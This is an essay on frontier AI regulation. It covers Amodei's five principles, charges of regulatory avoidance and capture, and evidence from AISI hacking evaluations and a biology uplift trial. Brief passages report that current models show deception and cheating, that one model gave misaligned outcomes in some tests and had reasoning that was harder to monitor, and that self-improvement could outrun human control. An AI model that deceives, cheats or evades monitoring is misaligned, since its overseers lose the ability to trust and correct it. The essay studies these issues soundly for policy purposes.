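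Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei writes that "the defection of one company" can endanger the public even if most companies are careful (quoted in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

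### From publishing a plan to stopping a model

Rules on developers range from requiring them to publish a document to ordering them to stop training, so a legislator can support some and oppose others.

The lightest kind of rule is **transparency**, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and risk assessments. Its weakness is that developers write these documents themselves. Zvi accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. He doubts that anyone could design a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

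**Incident reporting** is a small burden for a careful developer, but its value depends on what counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute attributes such gaps at least partly to uncertainty about how far the duty extends.

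Even these light measures have powerful opponents. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the senate.

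**Independent audits** let outsiders check whether a company follows its own plan. In September 2026, more than 100 AI experts signed a public letter calling for more independent oversight of the leading companies (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). **Mandatory testing** goes further because testers examine the model as well as the paperwork. But a test does not by itself stop a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could release a model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the requirement would be only as strong as the testing office's capacity.

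Licensing and the power to block can both keep a model off the market. Under licensing, a developer needs officials' approval before it can go ahead, whereas officials who only have the power to block must step in to stop it. This matters most when the agency is short of staff, because licensing would then delay safe models while blocking would let dangerous ones through.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023, favours something close to licensing. According to Libnanews' *AI*, in November 2026 he proposed an international authority, modelled on drug regulation, that would require companies to submit evidence of a model's benefits and dangers before selling it.

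The table gives some supporters of each measure, with dates where positions have changed.

| Measure | Some supporters |
|---|---|
| Transparency | California (SB 53); Anthropic (January 2026); Narayanan and Kapoor; a16z, but only for basic facts |
| Incident reporting | The EU (AI Act); OpenAI (June 2026); Anthropic (June 2026) |
| Independent audits | Illinois; OpenAI (June 2026); Anthropic (June 2026) |
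| Mandatory testing | OpenAI (June 2026); Anthropic (June 2026) |
| Licensing | OpenAI and Microsoft (May 2023); Hinton (November 2026) |
| Power to block | The EU (AI Act); a committee of British MPs (November 2026); Anthropic (for releases in June 2026, for training as well in November) |

### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's position became much stricter during 2026. In January Amodei still thought transparency laws were "the right place to start", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June he wanted "to go beyond transparency", and Anthropic proposed fines based on a company's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, as Quartz (2026) reported. Outside testers would examine models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei also wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw a model, and compared this to the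 inspection of aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

In September he went from arguing for checks on models to arguing for slowing their development. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. This process, **recursive self-improvement**, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which he considered a warning to the whole industry because similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

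He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

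Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do show deception and cheating, so he believes researchers could use an extra year or two to make later ones safer. This answers the complaint that a delay only postpones the danger, provided companies spend the time on safety.

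The second essay, of 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Stanton give the details:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
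2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model. The government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
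5. **Pacing.** An agency would set safety and security standards for each level of capability, and could stop the training or use of models that failed to meet them.

Under the fifth principle, unlike the second, the agency would not need to show that a model posed an imminent danger, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). It could stop the model simply because the developer's precautions were too weak for the model's abilities. Unlike OpenAI in its June blueprint, Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

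Anthropic says it has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may work on improving future ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. According to Zvi, companies have also not given embedded evaluators the promised full access, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal duty might overcome that reluctance, but it would also have to protect the secrets.

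Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted would have let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI doubted the plan itself, saying that it would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress has passed comprehensive rules.

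Scientists without Amodei's commercial interest support parts of his case. In October, about 400 of them, including Bengio and Hinton, argued in an open letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would initially have to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks. This is narrower than Amodei's plan, but it addresses what went wrong at OpenAI more directly.

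Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, did not sign. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*, he attributes the incidents to engineering failures, not to an existential risk from AI. He may be right, but governments regulate aircraft and bridges largely because engineering can fail. His point is a much stronger argument against a ban on advanced AI than against a containment standard.

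### Foreign developers

Some criminals already use models from Chinese developers, whom American law does not bind, and this weakens every American rule against misuse. Hot Air reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence that the two models are equally dangerous, but Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

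Stopping all work for 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of such a lead, and the loss could recur with every new generation of models. Amodei's waiting period would use up less of it because people could keep working without the new model's help. He would also protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips and data centres, guarding American models against theft, and cracking down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

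*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal. This reply is plausible as long as those companies depend on American models, but weak if they can advance on their own.

The worry that America will lose its lead is mainly an argument against rules that slow or block models. Reporting incidents takes developers little time, and requiring them to guard their models against theft would help preserve the lead. American rules can also prevent accidents inside American laboratories, whatever China does. Even in the case of misuse, a lead of several months gives hospitals and banks some time to prepare.

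### Thresholds that age

Hot Air reports a complaint that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic covers models trained with 10^25 operations, although current frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. If those figures are right, the draft might cover some of the small firms that Amodei says he wants to spare. But an agency could update the threshold, or a law could combine it with a revenue test, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties.

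Amodei would rather rely on a model's capabilities, but those are harder to measure. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that officials can't enforce a capability threshold until someone has developed a way to measure it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so officials could end up giving dangerous work a "stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

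These are serious objections to blocking, licensing and pacing, since a bad test could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. They matter much less for incident reporting, because a company can report what a model did without predicting what it might do.

### Incumbents and officials

Rules may also entrench the companies that can afford to comply. The risk is greatest with licences and expensive tests, which a newcomer would have to pay for before it earned anything, and smallest with incident reports. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. A waiting period might help smaller rivals catch up, since it restricts the most advanced models. But the effect on small firms would still depend on where legislators set the threshold for coverage, and on whether the largest companies helped set it.

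Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, worries more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei devotes pages to making AI safe and none to restraining the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's second principle does ask for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. According to *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, Amodei's June proposals also included safeguards on the government's own use of AI. Those safeguards would not stop an official from blocking a company's model for political reasons.

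This objection applies most strongly to licensing and blocking, where officials have the most discretion. But even without a statute, the Commerce Department could force Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. A law could require officials to publish their criteria, give written reasons and accept court review. Those limits would make abuse harder, but a president who wanted to punish a company could still do more with the power to block its models than with the right to read its incident reports.

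## The charge of regulatory avoidance, and how to test it

Some critics call enforcement and resilience inadequate and also accuse companies of **regulatory avoidance**, which means promoting a policy mainly because it spares the promoter from binding duties. Their claim about effects is that if the law concentrates on misuse and resilience, users bear the legal duties, while victims and taxpayers pay for the defences and the damage. Their claim about motives is that companies favour the policy for that reason.

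The claim about effects can be true even if the claim about motives is false. A developer might sincerely believe that a hospital can stop an attack more cheaply than the developer can, but the hospital would still have to pay for the defense.

### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

OpenAI's April 2026 paper on industrial policy, half of which dealt with building a "resilient society", drew the charge of regulatory avoidance within days. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* for Tech Policy Press, grants that OpenAI left testing before release to developers, but argues that after release it "hands everything over to the public". For example, OpenAI wanted governments to develop tools that protect models, detect risks and prevent misuse.

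Salvaggio suspects that OpenAI wants the public to fund safety work the company cut back. By his account, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, gave it 1 to 2%, and then dissolved the team.

Salvaggio also compares the paper with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill called for outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper proposed audits, incident reports and wider access to AI, yet the company had lobbied against the bill. Salvaggio allows, sympathetically, that OpenAI may have objected to a state making such rules, or to the details, rather than to the goals.

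Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, makes a broader case on the same website. Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, calls the paper an exercise in "corporate reputation management" by a company that fights binding laws and helped to weaken the EU's code of practice. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describing the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Leicht argued that changes as large as a public wealth fund or a new tax system need years of political effort, so they aren't a practical alternative to a bill that legislators could pass now.

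Salvaggio's "everything" is too strong, because OpenAI also envisioned audits before and after deployment for a narrow set of models that threaten national security, and wanted companies to report failures and near misses to the authorities. Its June request for mandatory audits and incident reports weakens the charge against its current position but does little to explain why it opposed SB 1047.

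### Bottles and guns

Critics of the AI industry often cite older industries that blamed users for the harm their products did. For example, in 1953 Vermont banned the sale of beer in non-refillable bottles. That same year, beverage and packaging companies helped found Keep America Beautiful, which campaigned against litter. The group popularised the word "litterbug", putting the blame on the person who dropped the bottle. The industry lobbied hard against Vermont's law, which was gone four years later, according to the Small Planet Institute (2016).

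The Container Recycling Institute's *Keeping America Befuddled* (2006) claims that fear of regulation prompted the founding of Keep America Beautiful. But the institute campaigns for bottle deposits, and part of its evidence is the timing of the founding. Keep America Beautiful's *Key Milestones in Our History* traces the group to an earlier meeting on roadside litter that also included the Boy Scouts, garden clubs and state highway departments. These participants did not sell bottles, so a wish for cleaner roads was probably also a motive.

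The group's later record is also mixed. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society resigned from its advisory board after some of the group's leaders opposed deposit laws, according to EBSCO's *Keep America Beautiful Is Founded*. SourceWatch's *Keep America Beautiful* reports that the national organisation does not officially oppose such laws, but some affiliates do.

The evidence is better on whether campaigns could replace rules. In testimony to Vermont's legislature, Collins (2025) quoted Keep America Beautiful's own 2020 study, which found that states without deposit laws had about twice as much litter per person from the types of containers those laws cover as states with them. The two groups of states may differ in other ways, but the figure suggests that appeals to users were a poor substitute for a rule on the product.

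The gun industry is a closer parallel because its case involves crime. Since 2000 its trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, has run a campaign with federal agents against people who buy guns for someone barred from owning one. In 2005 Congress passed a law the industry had sought, which shields gun makers and dealers from most civil suits over crimes committed with their products, with exceptions for some defects and for knowing violations of the law. Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to presume that users are liable for what a model produces rests on similar reasoning.

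The National Rifle Association, which represents gun owners and has taken money from manufacturers, has often responded to proposals for new rules by calling for existing laws to be enforced. But it also backed a 1986 law that generally limits federal agents to one routine inspection of a gun dealer a year, which makes those laws harder to enforce. The gun industry's trade association, by contrast, made enforcement easier by campaigning from 2013 for states to send missing records to the background-check system.

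Robert Ricker, a former gun industry lobbyist, declared in a 2003 lawsuit that industry leaders had long known they could do more to stop illegal sales and had resisted doing so. His declaration is direct evidence about motive and is stronger than a coincidence of dates, but it comes from one witness, and the industry disputed his account.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways, some of which count against developers. The developer of a hosted model can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts, whereas a brewer can't see where a customer throws a bottle and a gun maker can't take back a pistol. That developer has less excuse for leaving responsibility to customers, though an open-weight model is more like the pistol. But a bottle deposit is a simple rule with decades of results, and audits of frontier models have no comparable record, so the history of litter can't show that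 upstream rules for AI would work.

Industries also change their positions on regulation. Testifying for beverage companies, Dietly (2026) described $100 million of investment in bottle collection and said the companies were working on laws in several states that make producers responsible for packaging. A company's past opposition to rules therefore does not reliably predict what it will accept later.

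### The counter-charge

Opponents of upstream rules make the opposite accusation, that the large laboratories want regulation because it would hurt their rivals more than themselves. This would be a form of **regulatory capture**, in which regulation serves the firms it governs.

Suppose that audits and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, but one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10%. If a law required every developer to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, developers of open-weight models could not comply, however much they spent.

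The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies an old theory of regulation called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly welcomed the bans because they brought in customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, so the laboratories would be the bootleggers. The theory applies even if the Baptists are sincere and right about alcohol.

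The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate, which then help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

The laboratories also have commercial interests to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Mozilla supports open models, but if its estimate is roughly right, OpenAI and Anthropic face cheaper competitors just as they seek money from public investors. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing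 of their calls to slow frontier development "very suspicious". She still thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, takes a similar view. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations also matter. He worries that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. He still supports regulation, and points to the EU's duties on developers as a better model. *AI won't be safe until we rein in Big Tech*, which he wrote with Riekeles, had already argued that nobody can trust self-regulation to keep AI safe and open. For him, the danger of capture is a reason to keep companies from writing the rules, and it applies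 equally to a voluntary scheme they design themselves.

Some evidence goes against the counter-charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It suggests that a regulator would face pressure from many other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies whose business AI threatens.

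The actual proposals also spare many of the developers they would supposedly hurt. A draft federal bill would apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*), so it would be a poor way for closed laboratories to hurt open rivals.

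### How companies influence policy

Interviews suggest that experts worried more about weak rules than about companies using regulation against competitors, at least early on. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another said developers weren't seeking such barriers yet because they hadn't built a successful business from their products, a reason that has since become much weaker.

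In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Some said that companies pushed for rules on particular uses of AI, or on the businesses that deploy it, instead of rules on general-purpose models. Companies trying to avoid regulation would do this, but so would companies that sincerely believe uses are the right target.

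The study's sample was small and not random. The researchers contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and such employees might have defended the industry. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some accusations of capture are sincere, because companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, make them when it suits their interests.

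Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate, and violations or disputed readings of existing law. Companies and governments most often justified themselves by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their count also can't establish motive, since an executive who believes that a rule would stifle innovation may use the same words as one who doesn't.

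### When a motive matters

A company's motive does not refute its argument. Andreessen Horowitz profits if developers go unregulated, and Anthropic may profit if they are regulated. If self-interest made a claim false, both companies would be wrong about whether frontier developers need binding rules, but one of the two answers must be true. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate over its paper. But she told Goldman that this was a reason to make sure other people took over the conversation, not a reason to dismiss the paper.

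Anyone can check whether hospital backups reduce the damage from ransomware, no matter who claims it. But a developer's claim that its unreleased model adds little risk relies on tests that outsiders can't see. The public has to take the company's word for it, and the company's interest affects how credible the claim is.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a developer's interest in releasing a model can weaken its assurance that the model is safe. Suppose that half of all new models are dangerous, and that a tester with no stake in the release calls 90% of safe models safe but also 10% of dangerous ones. If this tester calls a model safe, the probability that it is safe is 90%. Now suppose that a developer eager to release calls 95% of safe models safe but also 60% of dangerous ones. Its assurance raises the probability only from 50% to about 61%. This can happen without the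 developer lying, since it might just stop testing when the results look good.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies that withheld details of their models and training data while publicising favourable examples. But companies sometimes disclose bad news. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes in 3.4% of cases on an internal test, down from 18.8% for an earlier model, but also that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. The statement about monitoring deserves more trust because it made the product look worse. Outside auditors would reduce the need to guess which statements to trust, whether the company wanted to avoid regulation or to capture it.

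### Five tests

When a company promotes enforcement or resilience in place of upstream rules, nobody can observe its motive directly. But a company that sincerely believes in these alternatives should behave differently from one that is trying to avoid regulation, and the tests below are based on those differences.

| Test | Sincere belief predicts | Avoidance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company accept a rule once lawmakers remove its stated objection? | It supports the revised rule or at least stops fighting it | It finds a new objection |
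| Does it pay for the alternative? | It spends amounts that matter beside the cost of the rule | It spends little, mostly on publicity |
| Does it lobby for public money for resilience? | It uses its political influence to get defences funded | It praises resilience but lobbies only against rules |
| Does its position change with evidence or with political pressure? | It moves after incidents or test results, even at a political cost | It moves when power changes hands or a bill looks likely to pass |
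| Do disinterested experts agree? | People with no stake reach similar conclusions | Support comes mainly from people the industry pays |

The test of **stated objections** can check Salvaggio's sympathetic explanation. If OpenAI opposed SB 1047 only because it was a state bill, it should accept the same duties in a federal law. A company may honestly have several objections and mention only the strongest, so one new objection proves little, but a long series is suspicious. The test also applies to the counter-charge that a laboratory supports rules to burden its rivals. If that is its motive, it should lose interest when the rules exempt small firms, but if it wants the rules for safety, it should still support them.

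**Spending** is informative because it costs a company more than making statements does. In April 2026 OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, for work on its policy ideas. It had received more than 400 responses by June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The offer is modest for a company of its size, and credits cost OpenAI less than their face value. But even generous spending can be a form of avoidance. If a rule would cost an industry $500 million a year, the industry saves money by spending $50 million on a campaign that prevents it. Spending should therefore be compared with what the company would save without the rule, and it is stronger evidence of commitment if it continues after the bill has failed.

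Leicht suggested a version of the **lobbying** test when he said that the AI industry should redirect its political money and skill towards the agenda in OpenAI's paper. But a developer that sells cyber defence tools would profit if it persuaded the government to buy them for every hospital. Lobbying for backups, security staff or disease monitoring, which the developer doesn't sell, would be better evidence of sincerity.

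It is often hard to tell whether evidence or pressure changed a company's position. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticizes Sam Altman for going from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision in 15 months, as political power moved towards deregulation. Nothing learned about AI in those months obviously made regulation less necessary. The summer of 2026 is harder to interpret because the attack on Hugging Face both provided new evidence of danger and increased the pressure for a law. The most informative cases are those where evidence and political pressure support opposite positions.

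**Agreement among disinterested experts** is better evidence that a company's argument is right than that the company is sincere, since a cynical executive can still be right. Finding such experts takes care. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees explained that companies don't need to pay academics to change their minds, because they can promote those who already agree. Such academics may be sincere, but their prominence can make a minority view look like a consensus. It also matters whether the experts endorse resilience as a replacement for limits on models or, like Bernardi and colleagues, only as a complement.

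## Whether stronger defences can replace limits on models

Legislators can judge whether resilience would work in place of rules without knowing why a company favours it. The formula used to test a16z's claim about attackers and defenders also applies here. Expected harm is the number of capable attempts, times the chance of success, times the damage. Limits on models mostly reduce the number of attempts, while defences mostly reduce the chance of success and the damage.

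Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so that one success is expected a year. Suppose also that the public will tolerate only about one success every ten years, or 0.1 a year. If defenders can only halve the success rate in the time available, the expected number falls to 0.5 a year, which is still five times too high. Limits on access to models would then have to cut the attempts from 100 to 20. If defenders could instead cut the success rate tenfold, the limits would be unnecessary. Under this **substitution test**, defences can replace limits only if they can reach the tolerated level alone and in time. Defences that fall short may still be useful, but only as a complement to limits.

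The real calculation is more complicated, because backups and similar defences also reduce the damage from each successful attack. If the target is an amount of damage and backups halve the loss from each success, the limits need to cut attempts only by a factor of two and a half. But limits probably stop the least skilled attackers first. If the 20 remaining groups are twice as likely to succeed as the average group was before the limits, the expected number of successes is 0.2, double the target. The numbers also change over time, because a limit on one model loses its effect as other models catch up, while defences take time to build.

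Nobody knows these numbers for any real kind of attack, and the target is a political choice. The test is still useful for working out what a piece of evidence can show, and its results differ between cyberattacks, biological attacks and accidents.

### Cyberattacks

Better models let more people attempt a serious attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability partly by the length of task it can finish alone, counted in the time a human expert would need. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then went well beyond that trend,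 according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimates for these two models are very uncertain, since only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the models solved almost all of them.

AISI also tests models on simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

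The test networks are easier targets than a well-run hospital's network. The model starts with access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The results are therefore good evidence that more people could attempt a long attack, but weak evidence about how often they would succeed against a real defender. AISI says it can't tell how these abilities would carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

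Organisations can lower the success rate by fixing flaws in their software before attackers use them. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of data breaches now start with such flaws, which have overtaken stolen passwords for the first time. But Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that, on average, attackers exploit a flaw seven days before the fix is released. Even a hospital that installed every fix on the day of its release would be exposed during that week.

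A few flaws that attackers discovered very early can pull an average down, so prompt patching still prevents some break-ins, but it can't prevent them all. Google Cloud reports that spies favour equipment such as routers, which usually lacks the software that would detect them. Verizon found that outside suppliers play a part in 48% of breaches, and a hospital can't patch its suppliers' systems. The hospital therefore also needs defences that work after someone has got in, such as a segmented network and backups. Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, so the situation may have worsened since.

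Defenders can sometimes act without waiting for a fix. After the PHP flaw came to light in October 2026, the British government took some of its websites offline. Nobody had reported a successful attack through the flaw when Eastern Eye published *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Taking a site offline is a reasonable precaution for an information page, but a hospital can't switch off its patient records for long.

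The time defenders have depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches two Chinese open-weight models with the closed Anthropic models that performed most like them.

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
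| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated networks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models of early and mid-2025. It trusts the results from short tasks more because it has many of those tasks and only a few simulated networks. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

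AISI warned that the lag might not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Results for the next leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were mixed. In a joint evaluation with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But it completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, only a few months after the first closed models had done so, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model.

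If officials had been able to keep every criminal away from the best closed models in August 2026, the criminals would have switched to Kimi K3, and their success rate on "The Last Ones" would have fallen from six or seven attempts in ten to one in ten. This comparison is rough because each model had only ten attempts and the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards. It still suggests that limits on the newest closed models were worth having that summer. The limits would have made no difference to the simpler attacks that Kimi K3 could already carry out reliably.

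A limit on a single company achieves even less, and here the evidence clearly favours resilience. By August, four publicly available closed models had completed the range in tests, so a criminal banned by one developer could try another's model. Once an open-weight model is as good as the restricted one, the ban stops only attackers who don't switch.

However, the lag might depend partly on limits on models. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may trail so far behind on exploits because it was distilled from a better model. If so, developers who restrict their models' most dangerous outputs can slow down the open models distilled from them, as well as criminals. The evidence for this is thin, and the restrictions would matter less if the Chinese developers learned to make the same advances on their own.

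Defences are almost the only option left against attacks that open models can already carry out, but they may not be good enough. Most break-ins are survivable, so a reasonable target need not be close to zero, and a bank with a large security team may meet it with defences. Small hospitals probably won't meet it without help. It was autumn 2026 before Britain announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, Eastern Eye reports. For attacks that only the newest closed models can carry out, limits and defences complement each other. A limit gives defenders a few more months to prepare, especially if developers give them access first, but that may not be long enough for a hospital.

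### Biological attacks

It is less clear whether AI increases the number of people who could make a biological weapon. Models do very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But someone who knows what to do may still fail to do it in a laboratory.

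Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Using a harmless virus, the participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet.

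AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

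This is the best public evidence on the question, and it is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. The trial would probably have detected a fivefold or tenfold increase in a novice's chances, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

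The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy supplies or join the steps into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could work only during the sessions, which made it harder. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but the researchers say no funder had authority over the design.

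The participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising. Another is that the models often gave bad advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

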